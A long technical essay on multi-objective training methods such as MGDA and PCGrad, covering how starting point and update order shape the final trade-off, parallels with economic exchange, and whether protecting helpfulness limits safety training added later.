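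But the rule also allows end points other than MGDA's (0.8, 0). Those of PCGrad and the weighted sum are in the reachable set from (0.8, 1), since neither loss is higher there than at the start. Each MGDA step can shrink this set, and once MGDA reaches (0.8, 0.5), x can only end between 0.46 and 0.87, which excludes both points. The weighted sum reaches (0, 0) by a path that breaks the rule, because L_2 falls from 1.04 to about 0.61 and then climbs back to 1.

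The third start shows more clearly which effects come from the rule and which from the method. At (8, 10) the losses are 181 and 149, and every point on the Pareto set improves on both, so the rule excludes none of them. MGDA still goes straight to (1, 0), where L_2 is at its minimum and L_1 is at its highest value on the Pareto set, even though L_2 started only slightly lower than L_1. PCGrad ends where it did from (0.8, 1), because both starts lie in the same direction from the origin and its endpoint depends only on that direction. The two methods preserve different features of the starting point, and neither feature is an obvious guide to what a developer wants.

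Attouch, Garrigos and Goudou (2014) prove in *A Dynamic Gradient Approach to Pareto Optimization with Nonsmooth Convex Objective Functions* that, for any convex losses, the small-step version of MGDA never raises a loss and ends at a weakly Pareto optimal point. They note that this end point is not too far from the start and is sometimes the nearest point of the Pareto set. It is the nearest point in the two-bowl example. With less regular losses, the end point is harder to predict from the start, which Ye and Liu consider a key disadvantage of the method. In the extreme case, training starts at one objective's own minimum and MGDA doesn't move at all.

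### Experiments that vary the start

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, tested this dependence. They adapted a toy problem from Yu and colleagues in which two losses over two parameters form a steep, curved valley. They ran each method from five starting points: (−8.5, 7.5), (−8.5, 5), (0, 0), (9, 9) and (10, −8). MGDA and PCGrad reached the Pareto set from all five, but each stopped at different points on it. The problem has no randomness, so the starting point alone accounts for the differences between runs of the same method.

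Ordinary gradient descent on the average loss also depended on the starting point in this experiment. In two of the five runs, it got stuck before reaching the Pareto set, jumping between the walls of the valley without moving along its floor. MGDA and PCGrad reached the Pareto set but stopped at a trade-off that nobody had chosen. Liu and colleagues designed CAGrad to avoid both problems. It keeps each update close to the average gradient, so with the right setting it can stop only where the average loss is stationary.

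Liu and colleagues then repeated the comparison on a small neural network with about 16,000 parameters, which had to classify both an item of clothing and a handwritten digit in each image. Over three runs, PCGrad concentrated on one task and MGDA on the other. They describe the two methods as converging "randomly on the Pareto set", but the results are weaker evidence than this suggests. They couldn't map the network's Pareto set, so they couldn't check that the runs had reached it. And if each method consistently favours a particular task, the choice of method explains the results better than the starting point does.

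The same paper has some indirect evidence from a harder problem, in which an image classifier learned from a few labelled images with the help of two auxiliary objectives. With 500 labelled images, adding MGDA to an existing training method reduced accuracy from 67% to 49%, because training neglected the main task. In four of six comparisons, results also varied more between runs with MGDA than without it. We would expect this greater variation if the end point depended on the start, but each condition had only three runs, and repeated runs normally differ in batch order as well as initial parameters.

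In other experiments, different starts led to similar trade-offs. In *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019), Lin, Zhen and colleagues ran MGDA ten times on a synthetic problem and found only solutions in the middle of the Pareto front, which is the set of loss values that Pareto optimal models achieve. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) reports a larger test, in which a very small linear network was trained from 300 random starts to predict three of the forces in a robot arm. The MGDA solutions it plots are all balanced, with no task sacrificed to the others, and the paper concludes that this holds regardless of the random seed.

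That conclusion is too strong, because the plot leaves out the 102 of 300 runs that had an error above 1 on at least one task. The data had a mean of zero and a variance of one, so a network that always predicts the mean gets an error of 1. A run that did well on two tasks but made little progress on the third could easily have been excluded. The remaining 198 runs still show that many random starts lead to similar trade-offs.

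Different random starts might lead to nearly the same result when a model has many parameters. Suppose the two-bowl example had a million parameters, with the best points still at −1 and 1 along one axis and at zero on all the others. If a random start has a length of about 1, each of its coordinates is typically around 0.001. MGDA keeps the coordinate along that one axis and reduces the others to zero, so it would almost always end within a few thousandths of the midpoint. An experiment that varied only the random seed would therefore find almost no dependence on the start, because random starts barely differ in how they balance the objectives. A model that had already learned one objective could still end up somewhere very different.

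This also makes multiple starts a poor way to explore the available trade-offs. *Multi-objective Deep Learning* (2024) warns that it may be very hard, or even impossible, to cover the Pareto set evenly by running MGDA from random starting points, and *SPREAD* (2025) finds that this approach does not by itself produce diverse solutions. Varying the weights in a weighted sum of the objectives can also miss trade-offs, because no choice of weights has its minimum on a non-convex section of the Pareto front. MGDA can reach such a section from a suitable start, as Ye and Liu point out, so dependence on the start isn't purely a weakness.

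No published study seems to vary the starting point of MGDA or PCGrad on a large network while holding the objectives, data and batches fixed. The most informative study would start from models that already do well on different objectives, then compare their final trade-offs. Without it, the argument that the starting point affects where training stops in large language models relies on the reachable-set proof, which is certain but applies only if training follows the finite-step rule, and on small examples that may exaggerate the effect.

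### Voluntary trade as an older parallel

Economists studied this kind of dependence long before machine learning researchers did. Attouch and colleagues trace the small-step version of MGDA to work in the 1970s by Henry, Cornet and Smale, who used it to model how an economy might allocate resources. Each objective in that model is a person's utility, a number that rises as the person becomes better off. A trade that both sides accept is a Pareto improvement. When no such trade remains, the allocation is Pareto optimal, which economists call efficient.

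Suppose Ann has nine apples and one loaf of bread, Ben has one apple and nine loaves, and each person's utility is the number of apples multiplied by the number of loaves. Both start with a utility of 9. An allocation is efficient here if each person has as many apples as loaves. Ann will refuse any efficient allocation that gives her fewer than three of each, because her utility would fall below 9. Ben will do the same, so Ann can end with anything from three to seven of each. This range depends on what they own at the start (their endowments).

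Where they end within that range depends on which trades they make. If Ann begins by swapping one apple for three loaves, her utility rises to 32 and Ben's to 12. Ann will now insist on at least 5.7 of each good, so an equal split is no longer possible. Her early gain limits later trades, just as an early drop in one loss shrinks the reachable set.

Foley makes this point about markets in general. The standard theory of competitive markets assumes that all trade takes place at the final equilibrium prices. In the example, the price would be one apple per loaf, and both people would end up with five of each good. Foley objects that real traders can discover those prices only by trading at other prices first. Their trades lead to an efficient outcome, but there is usually a continuum of such outcomes, and "the exact equilibrium reached depends on the path of transactions", so two people with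 the same tastes and endowments can end up unequally well off.

Ghosal and Porter (2010), in *Out-of-Equilibrium Dynamics with Decentralized Exchange*, study a version in which the traders know very little. One of two randomly chosen people proposes a swap that would improve their own position, and the other accepts unless it would make them worse off. Each person's utility never falls, and it can't exceed what they would get from owning everything, so it must settle at some level. With smooth utilities and a few conditions on who owns what, the final allocation is efficient. The argument that no-harm training converges is similar, and neither argument determines where the process ends.

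*Commodity exchanges as gradient processes*, by d'Aspremont and Tulkens, compares two continuous processes for moving goods between people, which parallel training on a weighted sum and training with a no-harm method. The first follows the gradient of a weighted sum of utilities with fixed weights. It reaches the same allocation from every starting point, but some people may become worse off along the way. The second divides each person's gradient by its length, which amounts to changing the weights during the process. Nobody ever becomes worse off, but the process no longer maximizes any weighted sum chosen in advance.

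Training that hurts no objective can sometimes still be steered to a chosen end point. *Accessibility of Pareto Optima* (Cornet, 2026) gives conditions under which every efficient allocation that no one ranks below the starting point can be reached by some process that harms no one. The two-bowl example has such a path from (0.8, 1) to (0, 0). It curves around (1, 0) at a nearly constant distance, so L_2 falls very slightly while L_1 falls from 4.24 to 1. MGDA and PCGrad don't take this path, but a method that steers towards a chosen point could.

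#### Where the parallel fails

In these models of trade, people care only about their own goods, and the total amount of each good is fixed. Conflict comes from scarcity, since Ben can't eat a loaf that Ann has. Training has no fixed total to divide. Every objective depends on the same parameters, and a single change can lower or raise every loss.

Because of this difference, dividing gradients by their lengths protects any number of traders in the process that d'Aspremont and Tulkens describe, but in training, adding gradients of equal length protects two objectives and not always three. If the second and third gradients each make an angle of 150 degrees with the first, the sum has a negative inner product with the first gradient, and the first loss rises. MGDA uses all the gradients at once, so it can find improvements that trade between pairs misses. For example, three people may each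 want something that only the next one has, so that no two of them can make a deal although a three-way swap would help everyone.

Trade models also usually assume convex preferences, which rule out the equivalent of poor local minima. Smale, whose *Exchange processes with price adjustment* (1976) belongs to this literature, proves elsewhere that when preferences are strictly convex and people always want more, the efficient allocations form a single connected set, which for two people is equivalent to a line segment. *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024) stresses that neural networks offer no such assurance, because training may stop at a point that is only Pareto stationary. Free trade in the models ends at an efficient result, even if an unequal one, but a no-harm training run may end with a network that is both lopsided and inefficient.

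Competition can reduce path dependence in a market but has no equivalent in training. The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth considered traders who may cancel a provisional deal when a better one comes along. As Donzelli explains, Edgeworth showed that a single price emerges in the limit as the number of traders grows. The no-harm rule prevents such renegotiation because training can't undo one objective's gain to look for a better overall arrangement. Adding objectives doesn't help either, since it usually gives the Pareto set more dimensions and so more places where training can stop.

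Finally, a no-harm rule protects a half-trained model's current losses the way a market protects people's endowments. An endowment is someone's property, which is a reason to require the owner's consent before taking any of it away. That reason doesn't apply to the losses, which belong to nobody and reflect whatever the developer happened to train first.

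## Why the order of updates changes the result

Training runs that start from the same point can produce different models if they handle gradients, batches or objectives in a different order. Order can matter within a single update in PCGrad and related methods, which correct each gradient against the others one at a time, though other methods avoid this. Order also matters between updates in nearly all gradient-based training, including training on a weighted sum, because a step on one batch or objective changes the gradients that the next step uses. The resulting differences may be temporary, but accepting only updates that hurt no objective can make them permanent.

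### The order of projections inside one PCGrad update

The order of projections matters when there are three or more objectives, because a later projection can undo part of an earlier one. With only two objectives, such as helpfulness and refusal, each gradient has only one other gradient to project against, so there is no order to choose.

The order of projection matters for the three gradients that broke PCGrad's guarantee earlier, with z = 0.1. If PCGrad projects the working copy of g_1 against g_2 and then g_3, the copy becomes about (0.75, 0.45, 0.22), which still conflicts with g_2. In the opposite order, it becomes about (0.01, 0.87, 0.22), which still conflicts with g_3. Whichever objective comes last is better protected. If PCGrad always used the listed order, the first objective would never come last, and its loss is the one that rises in this example.

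For this reason, Yu and colleagues shuffle the order separately for each working copy at every update, which treats the objectives equally on average. In the example, the average update over all possible orders is about (0, 0, 0.22), and a small step along it lowers all three losses. But each actual update uses only one combination of orders, so shuffling does not prevent harm. In six of the eight equally likely combinations, one objective never comes last and its loss rises.

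Randomizing the order seems to help in practice. Yu and colleagues compared random and fixed orders on MT50, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, and the random order did clearly better. Later methods have kept the random order. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), for example, still uses it when applying PCGrad separately to each part of a network.

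Another option is to compute every projection from the original gradients and subtract them all at once, as *Dynamic Soft Embodiment Grouping for Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does when training one system to control several kinds of robot. The order then can't matter, but the update may harm an objective in cases where ordinary PCGrad would not. Suppose the helpfulness gradient is (1, 0) and two refusal objectives both have the gradient (−3, 1). The method removes the same conflict from the helpfulness gradient twice, turning it into (−0.8, 0.6). The full update is then (−0.8, 2.6), which makes helpfulness worse. With ordinary PCGrad, no conflict remains at the second projection, and the full update of (0.1, 2.3) improves all three objectives.

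PCGrad+ removes the leftover conflicts by repeating the projections, but Hu and colleagues point out that it is still sensitive to order. Many directions conflict with none of the gradients, and a series of projections stops at the first one it reaches, which need not be the closest to the original gradient. Take

g_1 = (−2, 1), g_2 = (1, 0), g_3 = (1, 1).

Projecting g_1 against g_2 gives (0, 1), which already agrees with g_3. Projecting g_1 against g_3 first gives (−1.5, 1.5), which still conflicts with g_2, and projecting that against g_2 gives (0, 1.5). PCGrad+ accepts either result. The update is the sum of the three working copies, which is (0.8, 2.6) in the first case and (0.8, 3.1) in the second. Neither update raises any loss to first order, but the second reduces the first objective's loss 50% faster.

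Hu and colleagues contrast this with UPGrad, which moves each gradient directly to the nearest direction that conflicts with none of the gradients. Each gradient has only one such nearest direction, so the order of the objectives has no effect. Order doesn't affect MGDA either, because the convex hull of the gradients has only one shortest vector.

### The order of successive steps

Suppose training takes two ordinary gradient steps, one on a loss L_A and one on a loss L_B. The losses could measure different objectives or the same objective on two batches. H_A and H_B are the matrices of second derivatives of the two losses at the starting point θ_0. Multiplying either matrix by a small change in the parameters gives approximately the resulting change in that loss's gradient.

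A step on A moves the parameters to θ_0 − ηg_A. At that point, B's gradient is no longer g_B but approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A. The step on B therefore ends at

θ_AB ≈ θ_0 − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A

and the same argument with the steps swapped gives

θ_BA ≈ θ_0 − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_A g_B.

Both orders share the large first-order term. Subtracting leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

Mathematicians call the expression in brackets a commutator, because it measures how much the result of two operations depends on their order. *Commute Your Domains* (2025) derives a version for continuous training and uses it to judge training schedules. In *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, Sweeney (2026) proves that the error in the formula for two discrete steps is at most a constant times η³ if the losses are smooth enough and the steps are small.

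A small example confirms it. Let

L_A = ½(x − 1)² and L_B = ½(x + y)²

with training starting at (0, 0) and η = 0.1. The gradients there are g_A = (−1, 0) and g_B = (0, 0). A step on A moves to (0.1, 0), where B's gradient has become (0.1, 0.1), so the step on B ends at (0.09, −0.01). In the opposite order, the step on B does nothing and the step on A ends at (0.10, 0). The difference is (−0.01, −0.01). The formula gives the same answer, since H_B g_A = (−1, −1), H_A g_B = (0, 0) and η² = 0.01. The match is exact because quadratic losses have constant second derivatives.

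Order matters in this example because of curvature. The two gradients didn't conflict at the start, since one of them was zero. If both losses were linear, the order would make no difference, even if their gradients pointed in opposite directions.

In the original toy model of helpfulness and refusal, both losses curve equally in every direction, and the formula reduces to η² times the vector from the first objective's best point to the second's. Starting from (1, 1) with η = 0.1, a helpfulness step followed by a refusal step ends at (1.21, 0.81), while the opposite order ends at (1.17, 0.81). The model ends slightly closer to the best point of the objective whose step came last.

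This difference is small for one pair of steps, but taking k steps on A and then k steps on B makes its leading term k² times as large. For a hundred steps of size 0.01 on each, the formula gives the same order effect as for a single step of size 1 on each, though the formula is no longer accurate at that scale.

Sweeney's proof also covers updates that pass through a fixed projection, such as training only some of a network's layers. It doesn't directly cover PCGrad or MGDA, because PCGrad's projections and MGDA's weights change with the parameters. The derivation still works wherever the update direction d varies smoothly, if we replace each gradient with d and H with the matrix of d's derivatives. So we should expect order effects between no-harm updates too, although their size and direction will differ.

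### Order effects in language models

Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, tested whether the order of two training steps can be detected in real language models. The experiment used four Qwen and Llama models with about one to eight billion parameters. Each model took one plain gradient step on each of two kinds of text, A and B, such as computer code and news articles, once in each order. To identify which of the two resulting models came from which order, the test subtracted the second model's parameters from the first's and took the inner product of the difference with H_B g_A − H_A g_B, calculated at the original model. A positive result means that the first model trained on A before B.

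The test was right in 66 of 72 cases, or 92%, where guessing would give 50%. It was right in all 36 cases on the two larger models and in 30 of 36 on the two smaller ones. This is good evidence that the formula describes real networks, but the test is much easier than recovering the history of a model encountered outside an experiment, because it requires the original model, the two candidate data sources and both finished models. When only one finished model was available, accuracy was 78% for one of the four models tested and no better than chance for the other three.

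The formula also predicted the size of the effect for short runs. When Sweeney repeated the same batches on Qwen-3-4B, the difference in loss on held-out text was within 1% of the prediction after one step per source, but 26% smaller than predicted after eight. In a separate experiment that trained models on pairs of better and worse answers, subtracting the predicted difference from one model removed a median of 77% of the gap in held-out loss between the two orders.

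A few tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes, accounted for much of the difference. For code and legal text, nine of the 20 most affected tokens were single digits. Giving less weight in training to the ten tokens that contributed most to the difference reduced it by a median of 32% on Qwen-3-4B, while doing the same to control tokens had almost no effect. A difference this concentrated could easily go unnoticed in an average score over many tasks.

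#### How quickly the trace fades

Sweeney then trained pairs of Qwen-3-4B models further on a third kind of text, giving both models in each pair the same batches in the same order. The original difference mostly faded. Among the 18 of 20 runs that began with a clear trace of it, the median share remaining was 27% after four more updates, 14% after eight and 7% after 16.

These figures measure only the part of the difference between two models that lies along its original direction. The models could remain just as far apart while the difference turned in a new direction. In both runs that began with code and legal text, the measured part reversed direction within four updates and was still large. The experiment therefore shows that the original difference becomes hard to recognize, but not that the two models become the same.

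#### Optimizers that carry information between steps

The η² formula assumes that each step depends only on the current parameters, but AdamW's steps also depend on running averages of past gradients. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, shows that such averages generally make the order effect proportional to η instead of η², which usually makes it much larger because η is small.

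Momentum alone can make the order of updates change the result. With the usual setting, a gradient has only a tenth of its effect at once and the rest over later steps. After 16 steps, the first gradient has had 81% of its eventual effect and the last only 10%, so swapping them changes the result even if no gradient changes along the way. In the example with L_A and L_B, reducing η from 0.1 to 0.01 shrinks the difference between the two orders' results a hundredfold with plain steps but only about tenfold with momentum.

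Sweeney measured the same pattern in Pythia-1B, a language model with one billion parameters. The order effect grew roughly as η^1.99 with plain steps, η^1.00 with momentum, and η^0.91 with AdamW. The η² formula also predicts poorly for AdamW training. Over 1,020 trials that Sweeney cites, it correctly predicted the better of two orders between 47% and 57% of the time, depending on the number of steps.

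The larger effect can matter when developers compare training runs. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 random orders of each. At the highest of three learning rates, the mixture that was worse on average looked better in 44% of comparisons between single orders of each mixture. The mixtures differed only slightly in quality, so this doesn't mean that order would hide a large improvement.

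Part of the momentum effect is temporary. If training continues, the last gradients eventually get their full weight too, and the difference between the two orderings disappears to first order. With AdamW, the scaling of each step also depends on the order, so the difference may not disappear completely. Regularly reshuffling the data also reduces the effect of order, because differences in random directions partly cancel, while a consistent order can push the model the same way each time.

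### When the difference becomes permanent

Whether an order effect lasts depends on the training that follows. The two toy models took one helpfulness step and one refusal step in opposite orders, ending at (1.21, 0.81) and (1.17, 0.81). If both continue training on the equally weighted sum with η = 0.1, each step shrinks the gap between them by a tenth. After 50 steps, about 0.5% of the gap remains, and both models are close to (2, 0), the sum's only minimum.

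If the models continue with MGDA instead, the gap between them never closes. MGDA leaves x unchanged, as in the two-bowl example, so they stop at (1.21, 0) and (1.17, 0).

The no-harm rule can also make order matter where it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose a toy model's parameters are at (2, 2), where both losses are 4, and the developer has two fixed changes to apply. One adds (−0.5, −1) and mainly improves helpfulness. The other adds (0.5, −1) and mainly improves refusals. Without the rule, applying both leads to (2, 0) in either order, because addition doesn't depend on order.

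Now suppose the developer adopts a change only if neither loss rises. From (2, 2), either change passes. The helpfulness change moves the model to (1.5, 1), where the helpfulness loss is 1.625. The refusal change would then raise that loss to 2, so the rule blocks it. If the refusal change comes first, the model moves to (2.5, 1), and the rule blocks the helpfulness change because it would raise the refusal loss. Making both changes would put the model at (2, 0), where both losses are 2, far lower than at the start.

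Further training under the rule can't make the two models the same, however long it continues and whichever no-harm method the developer uses. From (1.5, 1), the only points on the Pareto set that raise neither loss have x between about 1.31 and 1.80. From (2.5, 1), the range is about 2.20 to 2.69, which doesn't overlap the first.

The effect of order depends on which model the gate uses as its baseline. If the gate compared each candidate with the original model at (2, 2), it would accept both changes in either order and reach (2, 0). A later change could then undo part of an earlier gain, as long as the result was no worse than the original on any objective. Smaller changes would also reduce the effect of order at first, because the gate would accept both kinds while the model was far from the Pareto set. Order would start to matter as the model got closer and it became harder to improve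 one objective without hurting another.

In real networks, training on a weighted sum may also preserve an order effect, because a weighted sum of neural network losses can have many minima. The no-harm rule does not preserve every difference, either. In the toy model, MGDA removes any difference in y. If two strictly convex losses share a best point, the Pareto set is that single point, and MGDA reaches it from any starting point.

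An order effect is therefore most likely to last under the rule if it moves the model along the Pareto set. In the toy model, the commutator points exactly along this set, from one objective's best point to the other's. Sweeney's experiments don't show whether this is common in language models, because they used ordinary training throughout and didn't map a Pareto set. They show that swapping even single steps leaves a measurable difference, and the k² growth suggests that order matters more when training on one objective finishes before training on another begins.

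## What the rule does to an objective added late

A developer who adds refusals to a finished assistant is training in an extreme order, because helpfulness has had all of its training before refusal has had any. Under the no-harm rule, refusal may then get only the changes that helpfulness has no use for. The argument that this leaves safety worse off, which we can call the entrenchment argument, runs as follows:

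1. By the time the developer adds the safety objective, training has brought the earlier objectives close to a minimum.
2. The no-harm rule protects all of those earlier objectives.
3. Any change that improves safety harms at least one of them.
4. Training therefore stops with worse safety than a weighted sum would have given.

Suppose the helpfulness loss is exactly at its minimum, and every model with a lower refusal loss has a higher helpfulness loss. Then the rule can't lower the refusal loss at all. Training from the same point on the helpfulness loss plus w times the refusal loss would lower it, for any smooth losses and any w above zero, as long as the refusal gradient isn't zero. The helpfulness gradient is zero at that point, so the gradient of the sum is w times the refusal gradient, and a small enough gradient step lowers the sum. Since the helpfulness loss can't fall any further,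 the decrease must come from the refusal loss.

The argument also holds when the earlier objectives have together reached a Pareto stationary point, even if some of them are far from their own minimums. If the weights that cancel their gradients there are all positive, a direction that raises none of the old losses can't lower any of them either, to first order, because the weighted average of their rates of change is zero. If MGDA had already stopped at a point, adding an objective won't make it move again, because giving the new objective a weight of zero still makes the weighted average of all the gradients zero.

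### When the objectives really conflict

The two bowls used earlier show what happens when all the premises hold. Let

L_old = (x − 1)² + y² and L_new = (x + 1)² + y²

and suppose training on the old objective has finished at (1, 0). The old loss is 0 and the new loss is 4. The gradients are (0, 0) and (4, 0).

MGDA never moves, because the shortest weighted average of these gradients is the old objective's zero gradient. PCGrad moves once. The gradients' inner product is zero, which doesn't count as a conflict, so it descends along their sum, (4, 0), and with a step size of 0.01 reaches (0.96, 0). The gradients there are (−0.08, 0) and (3.92, 0), which point in exactly opposite directions, so the projections remove both completely and training stops. The new loss has fallen only from 4 to 3.84. One-sided projection that protects the old objective takes the same step and stops there too.

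The finite-step rule would prevent even this small gain, because the step raises the old loss from 0 to 0.0016. The step's length depends only on the step size. With a step size of 0.1, PCGrad would stop at (0.6, 0), where the new loss is 2.56, and with a step size of 0.001 it would barely move.

An equally weighted sum ends at (0, 0), where both losses are 1. A developer who cares more about the old objective could give the new one a weight of 0.1. Training would then end at (0.8, 0), where the old loss is 0.04 and the new loss is 3.24. Compared with the old objective's minimum, the old loss is 0.04 higher and the new loss is 0.76 lower. The old loss rises so little because a smooth loss is nearly flat around its minimum. The no-harm rule therefore blocks the most favourable trades when the old objective has just finished training.

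If the developer introduces the objectives in the reverse order, with the same losses and methods, the result favors the other objective. When training starts at (−1, 0), the second bowl's minimum, and then adds the first bowl, MGDA stays at (−1, 0) and PCGrad ends at (−0.96, 0).

### When training stalls without a conflict

MGDA can also stall when the objectives are compatible. Let

L_old = ½(x + y)² and L_new = ½(x − 1)²

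with training starting at (0, 0), where the old loss is 0 and the new loss is ½. The old loss depends only on the sum of x and y, so it stays at zero anywhere on the line y = −x. At (1, −1) both losses are zero. A straight path along the line leads there from the start, and it never raises the old loss.

MGDA still doesn't move, because the old objective's gradient is zero. The starting point isn't Pareto optimal, but it is weakly Pareto optimal because no move lowers both losses. *Leveraging Variable Sparsity to Refine Pareto Stationarity in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu and Yu, 2025) gives an example with three objectives, w_0² + w_1², w_0² + w_2² and w_0² + w_3². All three are zero when every parameter is zero, and this is the only Pareto optimal point. But once w_0 and w_1 reach zero, the first objective's gradient is zero and MGDA can stop with w_2 and w_3 at any values.

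Hu and Yu split the parameters into blocks according to which objectives depend on them, then run MGDA on each block separately. This prevents MGDA from stalling in their example but not in ours, where the old objective has a zero gradient with respect to both x and y, so MGDA stalls in both blocks. The method also puts two parameters in the same block if two objectives each depend on both parameters. In a language model where every objective depends on nearly every parameter, there would be only one large block, and the method would reduce to ordinary MGDA.

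PCGrad does reach (1, −1). With a step size of 0.1, its first step follows the new gradient to (0.1, 0). The new loss falls from 0.5 to 0.405, while the old loss rises from 0 to 0.005. The old objective now has a gradient, (0.1, 0.1), which PCGrad can use to correct that rise. Every later step lowers both losses because it multiplies x + y by 0.9 and 1 − x by 0.95, so both quantities shrink towards zero.

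A strict gate after each step would reject the first step and keep the model at (0, 0). That rejection would be correct under the rule, but the rule still allows progress, because a step along y = −x would pass. The model would stay stuck because a zero gradient doesn't show which directions are safe, so a method that uses only gradients could find that step only by luck.

Quinton and Rey (2024), in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, introduce UPGrad, which takes the same direction as PCGrad when there are two objectives. They prove that for smooth convex losses, UPGrad's losses approach those of a Pareto optimal point, whereas the usual guarantee covers only weakly Pareto stationary points. Their theorem assumes that the weights on the gradients stay bounded. That assumption fails in our example, where the weight on the old gradient grows without limit because that gradient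 shrinks faster than the new one, but PCGrad still reaches the Pareto optimal point.

Another solution is to find the safe directions without using the old loss's gradient. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) does this for language models. The method runs the original model on general text, records the internal representations that reach its weight matrices, and permits only safety updates that leave the matrices' outputs for those representations unchanged. We can treat our example as a tiny model that multiplies two inputs by x and y and adds the results. The old objective's target output is 0 for the input (1, 1), and the new one's is 1 for the input (1, 0). A step towards the new objective moves in the direction (1, 0). Removing the part that changes the output for (1, 1) leaves (½, −½), which points along the safe line.

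A stall isn't always a reason to prefer a weighted sum, though. In *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal*, Varam and AlHajri (2026) built a problem in which one loss has two separate minima, only one of which also minimizes a second loss. From three starting points, MGDA, PCGrad and a weighted sum all stopped at points where the second loss was still above zero. With losses like these, conclusion 4 can fail even when a no-harm method performs badly, because ordinary training may get stuck too.

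Varam and AlHajri's method did reach the shared minimum. It follows one primary gradient as closely as it can while requiring every other objective to improve at no less than a set fraction of its fastest rate. But this requirement can harm the primary objective. If the primary gradient and another of equal length point in exactly opposite directions, any fraction above zero makes the primary loss rise.

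### How close real models come to a minimum

Both examples start where the old gradient is exactly zero, and large language models rarely reach such a point. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents the training of a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens of text. The model's loss on held-out text was still falling at the end, from 2.59 to 2.58 over the last 50 billion tokens. The median length of its gradient was about 0.13.

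The falling loss is better evidence than the gradient's length, which includes noise from small batches. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) explains that we shouldn't expect these gradients to reach zero, even near a minimum, when training passes over a large dataset only once. They can also grow for unrelated reasons. The gradient more than doubled in length towards the end of one run with a 120-million-parameter language model. Defazio attributes this to the interaction between a falling step size and weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also found that gradients tended to grow during training under two common step-size schedules.

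These gradients can stay long even when training is making progress. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) reports that gradients hardly shrank while GPT-2, an early language model, was improving steadily. They did shrink for a smaller image classifier and for the language model BERT when the optimizer suited the task. How close a model comes to a stationary point seems to depend heavily on the task and data.

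A defender of the entrenchment argument can reply that pretraining is the wrong comparison, because the protected objective may be a helpfulness loss on a small, fixed set of examples that training goes over many times. Defazio notes that gradients often approach zero in that situation. Even then, they may not reach zero. Varam and AlHajri compressed image classifiers in 330 runs, each with 300 passes through the data, and the smallest gradient they recorded for the main task had a length of 0.00047, compared with a typical value of about 2.

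A short gradient is still enough to slow MGDA badly, and enlarging the step doesn't fix this. When the gradients conflict, every loss falls at a rate of ‖d‖ per unit of distance moved, so a short d is also a poor direction for refusals. PCGrad doesn't have this problem, because its projection depends on the protected gradient's direction, not its length.

### What decides how much the rule blocks

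Suppose a protected loss is currently ε above its minimum. Near the minimum, moving a distance r in some direction raises the loss by about ½cr², where c is the loss's curvature in that direction. The reachable set therefore extends from the minimum by about

r = √(2ε/c)

A new objective has more room to improve if the old one is less fully optimized (large ε) or if the old loss is nearly flat in a direction that helps the new one (small c). If the developer protects several losses, a change has to stay within the limits for all of them.

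#### Unfinished objectives

Because r scales with the square root of ε, a little unfinished training leaves a surprising amount of room. If ε falls by a factor of 100, r falls only by a factor of 10. The next table is for the two conflicting bowls again, with training starting slightly away from the old minimum. It lists the lowest new loss in the reachable set, then the new loss where each method stops in the limit of small steps.

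| Start | Old loss at start | Lowest new loss allowed | PCGrad | MGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 0.1) | 0.01 | 3.61 | 3.63 | 4 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.62 | 4 |

PCGrad uses most of the available room to improve the new objective. MGDA uses none of it, because it moves straight to (1, 0) and removes all of the old objective's excess loss. An equally weighted sum would reach a new loss of 1 from all three starts, so the rule still greatly limits progress on the new objective. But in the last two rows the choice of method matters too, and a developer could mistake MGDA's stall for an effect of the rule.

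Imperfect enforcement can also let the new objective improve. In the example with compatible objectives, a single rise of 0.005 in the old loss let PCGrad reach the best point for both. Such errors are common in real training. Varam and AlHajri found that Adam's actual step kept the direction of change their method intended for a secondary objective on between 92.3% and 99.8% of steps. These errors weaken the protection but make a permanent stall less likely.

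#### Spare directions

A spare direction is one in which the parameters can change without affecting any protected loss. Linear models have such directions when they have enough weights. Suppose a linear model with n weights fits N old examples exactly, and the developer adds K new ones. If N + K is at most n and no example's input is a weighted sum of the others, the model can fit the new examples exactly, whatever outputs they require, without getting worse on the old ones.

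Neural networks aren't linear, but they often have far more parameters than they need. Lipton (2016) argues in *Stuck in a What?* that these extra parameters create vast connected regions of parameter space where the loss is the same. The parameters can keep moving through such a region during training after the loss appears to have settled. This is the strongest reason to doubt premise 3, since a large model may have many ways to learn refusals without changing its ordinary answers.

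However, spare directions help only if they lead to better refusals. If we add a third parameter to the two bowls and neither loss depends on it, the model gains a spare direction but the conflict doesn't change. Extra parameters also can't resolve a contradiction in the data. If the helpfulness data rewards a full answer to a question about poisons, and the refusal data rewards declining the same question, no model can satisfy both. For a model with plenty of parameters, premise 3 is therefore mainly a claim about what the two datasets reward. It is most plausible for borderline requests, such as chemistry questions that a student or a poisoner might ask.

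#### The number of protected objectives

To first order, each protected objective can block at most one direction. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with seven and eight billion parameters for safety while removing at most two directions from each update, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, which left billions of directions open. They prove that the projected gradient is the steepest direction for improving safety among those that leave both protected losses unchanged to first order.

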